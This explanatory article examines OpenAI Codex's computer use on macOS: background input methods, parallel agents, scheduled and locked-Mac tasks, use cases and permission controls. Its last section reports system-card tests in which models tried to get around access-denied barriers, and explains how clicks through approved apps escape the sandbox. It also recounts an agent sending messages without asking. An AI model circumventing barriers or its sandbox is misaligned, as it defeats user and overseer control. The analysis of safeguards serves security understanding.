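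**Games and 3D programs.** The 3D modelling program Blender, the game engine Unity and most native Mac games ignore events addressed to a single process. They accept a click only from the shared stream, and only after a mouse movement, so the agent has to bring the program to the front and move the real pointer. Cua Driver's first version did this automatically and returned focus almost immediately, but the user could see the pointer jump. In the current version, the program comes to the front only if the agent requests it for that action. Cua's *Troubleshoot* recommends making this request only while nobody is using the Mac.

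**Windows on another Space.** Since macOS 14, apps built with SwiftUI, Apple's newer interface toolkit, provide almost no accessibility tree while they are on a different Space. This includes System Settings. The agent may get only the menu bar, and Cua knows of no way to fix this without moving the window. Apps built with AppKit, Apple's older toolkit, are unaffected.

An agent can read a window that the user has minimised to the Dock and press its buttons through accessibility actions. But pressing Return, Space or Tab in one of the window's text fields has no effect, so the agent has to set the field's value directly or press a button such as Send.

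In most of these cases the agent gets no error message. Cua's documentation therefore distinguishes between whether an action was delivered and whether it had an effect. The driver marks each result as confirmed, unverifiable or probably without effect, and suggests what to try next. It starts with the accessibility action, then tries a background click, then a direct connection to the page if the target is a browser, and acts in the foreground only as a last resort. Codex's tools return a new view of the window after each click, so the model can notice a failure, but it has to infer the cause.

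OpenAI's announcement says Codex can use "all of the apps on your computer", but its published demonstrations don't test the hardest ones. In the video, Codex works in Spotify, Reminders, Messages and UTM, an app for creating virtual machines. UTM could have been a difficult case because it shows an entire second desktop as one image. Weinstein said Codex could set up macOS inside the new virtual machine, but macOS was still downloading when the demonstration moved on to Spotify. MacStories' tests used native Mac apps and Slack.

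### What Apple could change

Apple supports accessibility actions publicly, and screen readers depend on them, so this part of the method is fairly safe. The techniques for activating a background window are riskier because Apple doesn't publicly support them. If Apple removed the SkyLight functions, Cua Driver would lose its way of clicking on Chrome pages. Bridge's filter recognises focus messages by undocumented numbers. If Apple changed them, the filter would miss the messages and the agent would start taking the user's focus. Bridge says its approach may even rely on bugs in macOS.

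macOS already treats some synthetic input differently from real input. In *What replaced CGEventPost in my Stream Deck daemon*, Liu tried to start a dictation app on macOS 26.5 by simulating its keyboard shortcut. The shortcut worked on the real keyboard but not from Liu's program, even though the same Mac accepted a synthetic Return key in TextEdit. Liu concluded that WindowServer checks an event's source before matching it to system-wide shortcuts, and drops some synthetic events.

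Codex may not have the same problem. Liu's program used the shared stream and had no developer signature from Apple's signing system, which Liu thought might be why it failed. OpenAI's program has such a signature, according to Desktop Insights. But the case shows that WindowServer has the information needed to block synthetic events more widely.

A beta of macOS 26.4 had also disrupted other input tools. In *macOS 26.4 Beta* on Apple's forum, developers reported that key presses from a MacBook's built-in keyboard no longer reached the virtual devices that some keyboard-remapping programs use. They asked Apple whether the change was deliberate or a bug.

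Reports about macOS 27 describe changes to mouse input, but none that directly affects background clicks. In *Window dragging (via Title Bar) fails over Chrome Remote Desktop*, a post on Apple's developer forum, sangraal (2026) reported that windows could no longer be dragged by their title bars from a remote computer after updating to the beta. The developer suspected that WindowServer was ignoring drags that didn't come from a physical mouse. An Apple engineer asked whether the problem continued in the fourth beta, released on 20 July 2026, and suggested using Apple's Screen Sharing in the meantime.

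Another developer found that right-clicks no longer reached their app's menu bar icon, although Apple's own icons still responded (*Are NSStatusItem Interactions Still Allowed?*). That report concerns ordinary clicks by a user, but the same change could affect an agent that needs to open such an icon's menu.

Cua and Bridge send clicks to a single process in a background window, which neither developer was doing. Cua's current list of known limits has no entry for macOS 27. This suggests that the update didn't break Cua's method outright, though a published test on that version would be stronger evidence.

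## Running several agents at once, on a schedule or with the Mac locked

Several Codex agents can use one Mac at the same time, each in its own thread and app, with its own cursor. They work inside the user's macOS account, so they share files, a clipboard and signed-in browser sessions with the user and with one another. Conflicts are more likely over these shared resources than over the pointer or keyboard.

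At first, the Mac also had to stay unlocked. In May 2026 OpenAI let users control Codex from a phone, and a week later it added locked use, an optional mode in which Codex operates apps after the screen has locked.

### What happens in parallel

In *Computer use in Codex*, Weinstein starts tasks in UTM, Spotify and Reminders one after another. Codex began adding the reminder as the music was starting, so at least two tasks overlapped. The UTM task was only waiting for a download, which takes no clicking.

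Users don't always need a separate task for each app. MacStories gave Codex one request covering three apps and saw several cursors at work.

Coding agents can each work in a separate copy of a project to keep their changes apart, but this is optional. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, the user chooses between Local, which works on the project itself, and Worktree, which makes a separate copy using Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. OpenAI describes no equivalent for desktop apps. If two agents open Notes, they see and change the same notes.

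A developer might write a shopping app in a code editor while three agents work in other apps. One goes through the sign-up screens in Apple's iOS Simulator, which imitates an iPhone on the Mac. Another checks the shop's website in Safari, and the third writes up known bugs in Notes. The developer's typing goes to the editor, and each agent's clicks go to its own app through the background methods covered earlier, so in this example they don't interfere with each other.

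Then the developer finishes a change and runs the new version in the simulator, which restarts the shopping app halfway through the first agent's test. The agent sees the welcome screen again and may report a bug that doesn't exist. A separate copy of the code wouldn't prevent this, because both versions would still run on the same simulated phone. The developer would need to give the agent its own simulated phone.

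Only informal evidence supports OpenAI's claim that agents don't disturb the user's work in other apps. Weinstein's pointer stayed free during the demonstration, and the MacStories reviewer dealt with email while Codex worked. Neither Weinstein nor the reviewer checked whether a key press had gone to the wrong window. A better test would have someone type a known text for ten minutes while agents worked in three other apps, then compare the result with the original.

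### Where the work collides

OpenAI's guide *Use your computer with Codex* advises against running two computer-use tasks in the same app at once, according to Vaughan's *Codex App Computer Use* (2026). Vaughan explains that the agents compete for the window and lose track of its state. In Notes, for example, one agent might read the list and decide to open element 14. If the other agent adds a note before the click, element 14 may now be a different note.

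It's unclear whether Codex prevents two agents from operating the same app at once or only discourages it. Vaughan advises against it in one part of the article, but writes in the list of limitations that two agents "cannot" do it.

**The user and an agent in one browser.** OpenAI recommends giving Codex a different browser from the user's, which avoids some conflicts. In the example, the developer could browse in Chrome while the agent used Safari. Each browser keeps its own tabs and sign-ins, so the agent can't close the developer's tabs or sign the developer out of a site in Chrome. But if both browsers are signed in to the same shop account, an item the agent adds to the basket may appear in both.

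OpenAI's Chrome extension also lets the user and the agent share Chrome, keeping the agent's work in its own group of tabs while the user continues elsewhere in the browser, according to jxnl.co's *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026). The agent still uses the user's Chrome profile, so signing out of a site in one tab would normally sign the user out in the others. The Codex app's built-in browser doesn't use that profile or its sign-ins, which makes it safer for testing public pages but useless for a site that needs the user's existing session.

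A Mac normally has one clipboard, and Codex can use it too. If the developer copies a line of code and an agent then copies an error message from Safari, the developer may paste the error message into the editor instead. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex restores the old contents afterwards. An agent can avoid the problem by typing the text or setting a field's value directly.

**Settings and files.** An agent that turns on dark mode to test the shopping app may change the appearance of every app on the Mac. If two apps have the same file open, one may save over changes made in the other. Users can check changes to a project in Codex's review pane, but edits made through a desktop app may not appear there until the app saves them to disk and the project tracks the file.

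### Tasks that run on a schedule

OpenAI calls a scheduled task an automation. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, a standalone automation starts fresh each time and leaves its findings in an inbox called Triage. A thread automation resumes an existing thread, so the agent still has the earlier conversation. It can run every few minutes, every day or every week. Codex can also schedule future work for itself and continue a task over days or weeks, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

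jxnl.co describes using a thread automation to get a refund for a stolen package. Amazon estimated a wait of about 25 minutes to reach a person. The author told Codex to check the chat every five minutes, then every minute once someone joined, and to try to get the money back. Codex had secured the refund by the time the author came out of the shower. At that rate, the wait would take about five short checks, and the agent wouldn't have to watch the screen in between.

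The same method could suit longer jobs. Vaughan suggests having Codex open a site's main pages every night and take screenshots for comparison, or look at a dashboard every hour.

Scheduled computer use may need more access than users expect. Codex's sandbox has a read-only mode, a workspace-write mode that allows edits inside the project folder, and a full-access mode. OpenAI says that in the first two modes, an automation's tool calls fail if they involve working with apps on the computer. Taken literally, this means a scheduled task can operate apps only with full access, which also lets Codex change files, run commands and use the network without asking. OpenAI warns that full access carries elevated risk.

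OpenAI's computer-use documentation suggests otherwise, because it treats permission to use an app as separate from the sandbox. The jxnl.co article doesn't mention which mode the refund task used. The restriction may therefore apply to the Computer Use plugin, or only to shell commands that try to control an app.

OpenAI recommends trying the instructions in an ordinary thread before scheduling them. This can reveal a badly written request, but the scheduled run may still behave differently. Where an organisation's rules allow it, automations run without asking for approval, so a step that worked when the user was there to approve it might fail at night. OpenAI also tells users to specify what the agent should do each time it runs, what to report and when to stop.

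For work on a local project, the Codex app must be running and the project must be on the Mac's disk. OpenAI's beginner guide *Automations* (2026) adds that local automations work best when the laptop is awake.

Computer use originally needed an unlocked screen as well. If the Mac locked during a scheduled task, the computer-use step failed silently, according to Vaughan, who cites OpenAI's guide. Someone who scheduled a nightly test could find neither a result nor an error message.

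OpenAI hasn't explained why the lock stopped Codex. Apps keep running on a locked Mac, but macOS puts the lock screen in front of them and sends keyboard and pointer input to it. Codex can work in a window hidden behind another app, but apparently not in one behind the lock screen. OpenAI's eventual solution, which was to have Codex unlock the Mac before using an app, supports this explanation.

### Starting and steering work from a phone

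OpenAI introduced phone control on 14 May 2026, and locked use followed soon after, according to *Codex Computer Use and Locked Mac Remote Desktop* (Vaughan, 2026). To connect a phone, the user selects "Set up Codex mobile" on the Mac and scans a QR code. The user then confirms the same ChatGPT account and workspace on the phone and completes any extra sign-in step, such as a passkey, according to OpenAI's *Remote connections*. *Codex Remote GA* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by July the ChatGPT desktop app called the option "Set up Remote".

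The agent still runs on the Mac, with that Mac's projects, plugins and permissions. The phone sends it instructions and shows its progress. In a guide to the feature, OpenAI says users can start work, review code and send prompts that redirect an agent during a task. If the developer in the earlier example remembered an untested screen while out at lunch, they could ask Codex to check it in the simulator. If the agent opened the wrong screen, the developer could correct it from the phone.

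Remote access works only while the Mac is awake and online with Codex open. Otherwise, OpenAI says, access stops until the Mac is available again. Codex has a setting that keeps the Mac awake, and OpenAI advises users to leave the computer plugged in. Some people were already using dummy adapters to keep a Mac running by making it behave as if a display were attached, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

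A Mac that is kept awake may still be locked, because many people set their screens to lock after a few minutes or lock them when they leave the room. Before Codex supported locked use, someone directing it from a phone could have it edit code on a locked Mac but not operate the Mac's apps.

### How locked use works

OpenAI announced locked use on 21 May. It is off until the user enables it in Codex's settings, and it requires the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* explains that Codex also needs an authorization plug-in, a type of add-on that can affect whether macOS unlocks the computer. Codex installs the plug-in when the user turns on locked use. Companies use the same Apple mechanism to add their own checks when employees log in.

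OpenAI's description gives the following sequence:

1. After the Mac has locked, the user sends a task from a connected device, such as a phone.
2. When the agent needs to use an app, Codex checks whether the request to unlock comes from an active, trusted computer-use turn. A turn is one round of work by the agent. If the check fails, Codex refuses, and the user may have to unlock the Mac by hand.
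3. Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac, covers every connected display and blocks anyone nearby from using the computer.
4. The agent works in the apps behind the cover.
5. If someone touches the keyboard or moves the pointer, Codex locks the Mac again. It can't unlock it automatically until a person has done so manually.

A person at the Mac sees the message "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press any key or click to unlock. OpenAI posted a picture of the message with its announcement, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Under the rules above, pressing a key should bring up the normal lock screen, not the desktop that Codex was using.

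| State of the Mac | Can Codex operate its apps? |
|---|---|
| Awake and unlocked, with Codex open | Yes |
| Awake and locked, with locked use off | No |
| Awake and locked, with locked use on | Yes, during an active and trusted turn |
| Asleep or offline | Not from a phone |
| Codex closed | No |

A MacBook normally sleeps when the lid closes, so locked use alone doesn't let Codex work on a laptop in a bag.

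### What OpenAI promises, and what remains untested

OpenAI says that locked use isn't a general way to unlock a Mac remotely, and that other apps on the computer can't use it to unlock the Mac. OpenAI hasn't published how the plug-in recognises a trusted turn or how many seconds the permission to unlock lasts.

It's also unclear how long the Mac can stay unlocked behind the cover. Vaughan describes the unlocked period as limited to the current turn. OpenAI says only that the permission is short-lived and applies to the current attempt to unlock, which limits when Codex can unlock the Mac but not how long it stays unlocked afterwards. During that time, Codex's cover and its detection of local input provide much of the protection that the macOS lock screen normally would. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if Codex crashes during a task.

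OpenAI also doesn't say whether a scheduled task counts as trusted. Its instructions begin with a person sending a task from another device. Vaughan suggests starting a long simulator test, locking the Mac and going to bed, but doesn't report trying it. Anyone relying on a nightly automation would first need to test it with the screen locked.

It is uncertain whether anyone outside OpenAI has tested the safeguards. Vaughan's article lists them from OpenAI's documentation and doesn't include any tests. A security researcher could check several of them without the source code. For example, the researcher could plug in another monitor during a task and see whether Codex covers it before the desktop appears, or force Codex to quit and see whether the Mac locks. The researcher could also connect through screen sharing, or have a second program try to unlock the Mac during the short period when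 Codex is allowed to.

These tests would cover someone at the Mac or another program on it, but a person who gets hold of a paired phone while it is unlocked may also be able to send tasks to the locked Mac, unless OpenAI requires another check that its description leaves out. An owner who has locked the Mac and left is also less likely to notice when an agent clicks the wrong thing, and can't follow OpenAI's advice to stay present when Codex handles payments, passwords or security settings.

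## What it is for: testing apps, frontend work and software without an API

OpenAI's launch announcement suggests three uses for developers: testing apps, making frontend changes, and "working in apps that don't expose an API". The frontend is the part of a website or app that people see and click. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data or actions from another. Each use depends on something Codex can get only from the graphical interface, so OpenAI recommends computer use for work that Codex can't easily check through files or command output.

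### Testing an app

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* gives a recipe for fixing a bug in which clicking Save sometimes shows "Saved" but doesn't keep the change. The developer lists the steps that trigger the bug, which are to start the app, open the settings page, switch on alerts, save, and refresh the page. Codex should repeat those steps after the fix. In a shorter version of the recipe for code editors, Codex proposes a fix and tells the developer how to check it in the interface. With computer use, Codex can do that check itself.

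In OpenAI's sample prompt for computer use, Codex has to reproduce a bug in an app's onboarding, the screens that introduce the app to a new user. It then has to fix the smallest piece of code that causes the bug and go through the same screens after each change.

Suppose a developer is building an iPhone app that reminds people to water their plants. New users enter a name, choose a reminder time and press Finish. If they go back to correct the name, Finish stops working. The developer asks Codex to fix the bug, using Apple's iOS Simulator.

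| Step | What Codex does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds the app and starts it in the simulator | Shell commands |
| 2 | Enters a name, continues and chooses a time | Interface actions |
| 3 | Goes back, corrects the name, continues and presses Finish | Interface actions |
| 4 | Reads the window and sees that the same screen is still open | Interface reading |
| 5 | Searches the code and finds that going back erases the chosen time | Shell commands |
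| 6 | Changes the code to keep the time | File edit |
| 7 | Rebuilds the app, deletes the old copy from the simulator and installs the new one | Shell commands |
| 8 | Repeats steps 2 and 3 | Interface actions |
| 9 | Reads the window and sees the app's main screen | Interface reading |
| 10 | Runs the project's automated tests | Shell commands |

The build succeeds in steps 1 and 7 because the faulty code is valid. A crash would probably leave an error message in a log, but a button that does nothing may leave no trace outside the interface. Codex deletes the old copy in step 7 because data saved during the first attempt could affect the second.

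Codex runs shell commands itself, without clicking through a terminal app. According to OpenAI, it can also read the terminal built into the Codex app, so a developer whose build fails there doesn't need to copy the error into the chat.

Codex can run the same kind of test on a real phone. A longer version of the jxnl.co article has a sample prompt in which Codex opens iPhone Mirroring, Apple's app for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and reproduces an onboarding bug. Codex then takes a screenshot of the failure before fixing the code. Because the Mac receives the phone's screen as a picture, Codex probably has to click at estimated coordinates more often than in an ordinary Mac app.

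One successful run is weak evidence that a bug is fixed if the bug appears only sometimes, like the Save bug in OpenAI's manual. The manual's prompt also asks for a regression test, an automated test that fails if the bug returns. The developer can run that test after every change, usually in seconds. Codex takes much longer to go through the screens, so it makes sense to use the interface to find the bug and confirm the fix, and the automated test for repeated checks.

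Computer use can also find problems that nobody has reported. *Computer and browser use in Codex*, from Lenny's Newsletter, describes using Codex to test an onboarding flow on mobile more thoroughly than the author ever would by hand. It also describes how the author's husband has Codex impersonate different kinds of user, which reveals difficulties that the person who built the product can't see. The article reports better results from short prompts than from detailed instructions. A short prompt can still name the exact app, window or flow, as OpenAI asks users to do. For example, a developer can name the onboarding flow and the expected result without listing every click.

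### Frontend work

A frontend change can be correct code and still look wrong. A label may run past the edge of a button on a narrow screen, or a pop-up may cover the number it explains. Codex has to see the rendered page to catch these faults reliably.

During development, a website usually runs on the developer's own computer, at an address beginning with "localhost". OpenAI recommends checking these local pages in the Codex app's built-in browser before trying computer use. OpenAI's *In-app browser* describes a view of the page shared by the user and Codex. Codex can click, type and take screenshots. The user can select part of the page and attach a comment, or try a different font, colour or spacing and send the result to Codex as an instruction.

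Jason Liu, who wrote the jxnl.co article, often asks Codex for a single-page website and then leaves comments such as "these controls need more room". Codex receives a screenshot and details of the selected element with each comment, so Liu doesn't have to explain which controls need changing.

Because the in-app browser is separate from Chrome, a mistake on a local test page can't affect an email account that is open there.

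Codex can get information from this browser that a screenshot doesn't contain. *Codex Browser Use Developer Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an update on 11 June 2026 added a Developer mode with access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the connection that debugging tools use to inspect a page. Through it, Codex can read a page's error messages and network requests and measure how long the page's code takes to run, according to EastonDev's *Codex Computer Use and the In-App Browser in Practice*. If a shop's product list is blank, for example, a screenshot shows only an empty space, but the network record might show that the server refused to send the products. Vaughan says the same update made browser use up to twice as fast by reducing exchanges between Codex and the page.

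OpenAI released its Chrome extension on 7 May, according to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* (2026). It suits pages that depend on the user's existing session. For example, a sales dashboard may display correctly with test data but break for a real account with thousands of orders. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists Gmail, Salesforce, LinkedIn and companies' internal tools as typical uses. To upload a file from the Mac, the user first has to give the extension access to local files in Chrome's settings.

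At first, the in-app browser couldn't sign in to websites, so developers had to use Chrome for anything behind a login. In the later ChatGPT desktop app, the built-in browser supports sign-ins, extensions and downloads, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It still keeps its own cookies and accounts. A developer can now create a test account there and use Chrome only for tasks that need its existing sessions, open tabs or installed extensions.

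Frontend work needs full computer use when it goes beyond these two browsers. The Chrome extension can't show how a page looks in Safari, for example, or test a desktop app built with web technology. Computer use also suits a sign-up process that starts on a website and continues in a Mac app. If all the work is in Chrome, Liu recommends the extension, because it gives Codex the tabs and page information it needs without giving it access to the rest of the desktop.

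### Software without an API

A calendar's API might return a list of every meeting on Tuesday with exact times and names. Without the API, Codex has to open the calendar, find Tuesday and read the meetings from the window. It may miss one if the calendar hides some of a crowded day's meetings behind a "3 more" label.

A plugin usually works through an API, so it gives Codex exact data and avoids the cycle of looking, clicking and waiting. OpenAI advises preferring plugins for reading data and for operations that users want to repeat. Liu adds that a Slack plugin can retrieve a conversation more precisely than clicking around Slack, and that a GitHub plugin's actions are easier to inspect afterwards than clicks on GitHub's website. Liu's rule is to use the narrowest tool that can finish the job.

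| Tool | Where Codex works | Good fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin or MCP server | Directly with a service | Retrieving a Slack conversation or a list of bugs |
| In-app browser, `@Browser` | A browser with its own cookies and accounts | Local pages, public sites and comments on a design |
| Chrome extension, `@Chrome` | The user's own Chrome | Existing sign-ins and work across several tabs |
| Computer use, `@Computer` | Mac apps the user has approved | Mac apps, simulators, system settings and work across apps |

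Liu puts similar rules in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex reads automatically, to avoid choosing a tool for every task.

Codex may need computer use even for an app that has an API, because the available plugin might not cover every action. In one of Liu's projects, Codex read feedback in Slack and produced a new edit of a launch video. The Slack integration couldn't upload files, so Codex clicked "Add file" and posted the video through computer use. It did everything else with faster, more precise tools.

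Structured tools can also return more than the screen shows. Liu opened a post on X in the in-app browser and asked Codex to investigate the discussion. Codex identified the post from the open page, then used a command-line tool to retrieve 38 replies, including some that weren't visible on the page.

To get Liu's refund from Amazon, Codex used a thread automation to keep checking the customer-service chat and a Goal that set the intended result, getting the money back. With only the scheduled checks, Codex could have stopped after reporting that someone had joined the chat.

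The refund shows that Codex can wait for a person, hold a conversation and finish a task in software that wasn't designed for agents. But it is a single success, and Liu doesn't include the messages Codex sent. Liu also appears to work for OpenAI, since the longer article refers to "our models". Codex wrote to Amazon while Liu was away, which goes against Liu's usual rule that it should ask before sending anything. If the chat was on Amazon's website, Liu's later advice would be to prefer the Chrome extension to computer use.

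Liu asked other people for their most ambitious tasks. One had applied for a visa to Europe's Schengen area, another paid monthly Airbnb taxes through a county website, and a third repaired a virus-infected PC that kept restarting. These anecdotes are brief, but they suggest that computer use helps most with occasional tasks in software that may never have a Codex plugin, such as a county tax website that a resident may need for only a few minutes a month.

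Agents may need to click less in future on websites whose owners provide tools for them. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes support for WebMCP, a proposed standard for offering such tools directly to an agent. A shop could provide a tool for changing the basket, for example, so the agent wouldn't have to find the right buttons. Liu had already used site tools on a music-writing website, where Codex rewrote the harmony, changed the tempo and saved the track. Liu did this through Chrome, but OpenAI's help page says site tools work only in the built-in browser. OpenAI may have changed the feature, or Liu may have used an earlier route.

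### Four months of use by one writer

The longest published account of regular use comes from Zac Hall, an editor at 9to5Mac who describes himself as a writer, not a programmer. Hall (2026) reports in *Lil Finder Guy pet was the gateway* that by early June, Codex had built two Mac apps for him in about a month. One, called Flow, tracks changes in the App Store. The other displays a social network in a narrower window than Chrome allows. Hall used the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan and never opened Xcode, Apple's program for building apps.

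A year earlier, Hall had tried to build a replacement for Launchpad, the app menu that Apple removed from macOS. ChatGPT gave instructions, and Hall copied code into Xcode and sent back screenshots of the errors. The app never worked as intended, and Hall deleted the project. Hall credits much of the improvement since then to models and an app made for coding, but says computer use made "all the difference in the world" because Codex could work in the background while Hall used the Mac.

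According to 9to5Mac's *How I'm using Codex and ChatGPT on my Mac* (2026), Hall started using Codex daily in May and was still using it at the end of August. Hall now had separate apps for social media and news feeds, each in a column 275 pixels wide. Better Battery, which Hall offers free, makes the battery percentage easier to read in macOS 27. Better Remote, which controls an Apple TV, had reached the Mac App Store. Hall could also count the 9to5Mac articles that had started with something found in Flow, which is a better measure of the app's value than the time spent building it.

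Hall's account shows that someone without programming experience kept using Codex and published an app made with it. It is weaker evidence about computer use itself, because neither article describes a particular bug that Codex found by clicking through an app, and Codex could have written much of the code without that ability. Hall also trusted the feature partly because its developers had created Workflow and Shortcuts. Someone unfamiliar with those apps might be slower to let an agent operate their Mac.

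### Showing Codex a window or a procedure

When a problem is easier to show than to describe, a user can send Codex an Appshot of the front window. The text that comes with the picture can include content "beyond what's visible onscreen", according to OpenAI's description in 9to5Mac's *Codex for Mac updated with new Appshots feature*. Codex may therefore receive all of a long error message even if the picture shows only the beginning.

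Appshots work better in some apps than in others. With Google Docs and Gmail, Codex sometimes receives only the part of the content visible on screen, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI Appshots turn any Mac window into context for Codex*. Anyone sending a long document this way should check that Codex has received the end of it.

An Appshot normally starts a new thread. If the user has recently worked in an existing thread, the Appshot goes there instead, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI adds Appshots to Codex for Mac*. Vaughan's *Appshots* (2026) reports that since 23 July, a person talking to ChatGPT by voice can also share the front window this way if they have turned on the Screen Context setting. A developer can then describe a fault aloud while the model sees it.

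Liu explains that Appshots are for pointing something out to Codex, which needs computer use to act in the app. For example, a user could send Codex an Appshot of an unfamiliar tax form, ask what one of the boxes means, and then fill in the form themselves. If the user wants Codex to fill it in, the same thread can continue with computer use.

OpenAI added Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 and suggests using it for repeated tasks, such as filing an expense or downloading a regular report. The user selects "Record a skill" in the Plugins menu, approves the recording and performs the task on the Mac. When the user stops recording, Codex writes a skill that explains when to use the procedure, what information it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. To repeat the task, the user starts a new thread and supplies only what has changed, such as a different receipt.

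Researchers have worked on this idea, known as programming by demonstration, since the mid-1980s. *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that older macro recorders repeated each recorded click exactly, so they failed if a window moved slightly. Codex instead writes a plain-language description of the task. If the Submit button moves elsewhere on the expense form, the model can look for it again. It can also replace some demonstrated clicks with a plugin or browser tool.

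The disadvantage is that the model interprets the instructions every time, so two runs may differ. A single demonstration also doesn't show the user's reasons. If an employee files a train ticket under "Client travel" because the journey was for a client, Codex might conclude that every train ticket belongs there. OpenAI advises users to edit the skill afterwards to include such decisions, along with naming rules and default values. It recommends the feature for procedures with stable steps and a clear way to tell whether they succeeded.

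### Tasks that suit it badly

Computer use is a poor choice when a command, file edit or plugin can do the same work. Liu says it is usually the slowest option, and EastonDev adds, without giving measurements, that screenshots and repeated actions use more of the model's capacity than ordinary coding. In its July announcement, *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*, OpenAI promised faster computer use with GPT-5.6. Even so, one command should be enough to change a price in 500 database records, and Codex could make a mistake in any of the 500 forms it would otherwise have to go through.

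Codex sees the screen only in screenshots taken between actions, so it may miss a menu that flickers for a fifth of a second. For the same reason, it can test whether a game's settings menu opens but not whether the game's controls respond quickly enough for a player. A screen recording or a measurement inside the program would be more useful for these checks.

The tools that Kuriyama examined return text and images, so Codex can see that a music app shows a song as playing but can't tell from those tools whether any sound is coming out. When Codex rewrote Liu's music, it could work with the notes and tempo on the page, but Liu had to judge how the result sounded.

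In a drawing program, Codex could probably export a drawing through a menu, but moving a curve by two pixels would be harder because Codex often has to estimate positions from a picture. If the program has its own scripting tools, they allow exact measurements.

OpenAI doesn't let computer use operate terminal apps or Codex itself, because an agent could use them to get around Codex's security rules. Codex also can't authenticate as an administrator or approve macOS security and privacy prompts. This can interrupt the app testing that OpenAI recommends. For example, if a new Mac app asks for camera access during onboarding, Codex can reach the prompt, but the developer has to answer it before the test can continue.

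Payments, passwords and account settings are also a poor fit for unattended work, because OpenAI advises users to stay present for them. Codex could fill in a bank transfer in the background, but the user would need to watch it so closely that making the transfer by hand might be quicker.

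## Permissions, confirmations and the risks they leave

Before Codex can press a button in another app, it needs macOS permission to see and operate apps, and the user's approval for that particular app. OpenAI also bans a few targets. Inside an approved app, a written policy sets out when the model should stop and ask for confirmation. macOS enforces the broadest of these controls, but preventing harmful clicks inside an approved app depends mostly on the model following its instructions.

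| Control | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions | macOS | Almost every app, once the user grants both |
| Approval of each app | The Codex app | Everything inside an approved app |
| Fixed bans | Probably the Codex app | Other programs that can run commands |
| Confirmation policy | The model | Mistakes, manipulation and risks the policy doesn't list |

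### What macOS permits

macOS grants Screen Recording and Accessibility to Codex as a whole, not for one target app at a time. With both permissions, as heise notes, the program can in principle do anything on the computer. macOS doesn't check why Codex is clicking, so it can't tell a click the user wanted from one that a malicious web page prompted. A user who withdraws the permissions in System Settings stops Codex from seeing or controlling every app at once.

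macOS sometimes asks a further question. For TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, a reviewer tested the later ChatGPT desktop app after allowing it to use any app. ChatGPT still asked before working in Keynote, and macOS then asked whether ChatGPT could control Keynote. The macOS prompt was probably about Apple Events, which need separate permission for each target app. ChatGPT seemed to have built the presentation itself and used Keynote only to convert it, so ordinary clicks in a window may not trigger this prompt.

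### Approving an app

Codex asks for permission during a task before it uses an app. According to Vaughan, the user can refuse, allow the app once or choose "Always allow". The user can later remove the app from the "Always allow" list in Codex's settings. OpenAI says Codex can see and act only in apps the user has allowed.

The approval covers the whole app. An agent could do little damage in Calculator, but approval for Mail covers every account and message, and approval for Chrome covers every site where the user is signed in. Vaughan gives the example of a developer signed in to the Amazon Web Services console that controls a company's live servers. If the developer approved Chrome just so Codex could check a page's layout, Codex could also reach the console.

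In April, Vaughan found no way to give computer use its own browser profile. A user can get a similar effect by approving only a second browser that isn't signed in to anything.

Approval for one app can also affect another. If Codex clicks a link in Notes, macOS normally opens the page in the default browser, even if the user hasn't approved that browser for Codex. Codex would need approval to read the page, but the page would already have loaded, and the link's address could have carried information to the site.

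### The fixed bans

The bans cover terminal apps, Codex's own window, administrator logins, and macOS security and privacy prompts. A command typed into a terminal app would run with the user's permissions, outside the sandbox. An agent that could click in Codex's window could approve its own requests.

OpenAI doesn't say what enforces these bans. They don't appear in Kuriyama's published extract from the model's instructions, which suggests that the program blocks these targets without relying on the model. Nobody has published a test of this.

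It's also unclear whether the ban on terminal apps covers other programs that can run commands. Visual Studio Code has a built-in terminal, and Apple's Script Editor and Shortcuts can run scripts. OpenAI mentions only terminal apps in its documentation, so users who rely on the sandbox have a reason not to approve these three programs.

An agent that meets a barrier may also look for a way around it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents by design try other paths after a user denies a request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests that each began just after the model had met a barrier in a simulated workplace, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the previous model, tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, compared with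 19% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, and most of the situations had low stakes.

### Why the sandbox doesn't contain a click

The sandbox covers only what Codex does directly. When Codex clicks something in another app, that app acts with its own access to files and the network.

Suppose Codex may edit only one project folder, and the user asks it to tidy up some old documents. If Codex tries to use a shell command to delete a tax return in the Documents folder, the sandbox blocks it and Codex has to ask for approval. But if the user has approved Finder, Codex can select the same file there and choose "Move to Bin", because Finder isn't in the sandbox. Similarly, Codex needs approval to run a command that uses the network, but if the user has approved Safari, Codex can go online through it.

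Vaughan's article is inconsistent about what the sandbox covers. Vaughan explains that it doesn't govern clicks and typing, but also claims that an agent limited to the project folder can't change files elsewhere "even when triggered through a GUI workflow". That claim is true of edits Codex makes directly, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's warning that computer use can affect apps and the system outside the project.

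The permission menu in the ChatGPT desktop app has the same limit. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") describes three modes, which ask the user for approval, let an automatic reviewer decide, or give full access. The modes govern local operations such as editing files, running commands and using the internet. Choosing the most cautious mode doesn't reduce what Mail or Finder can do once Codex is operating it.

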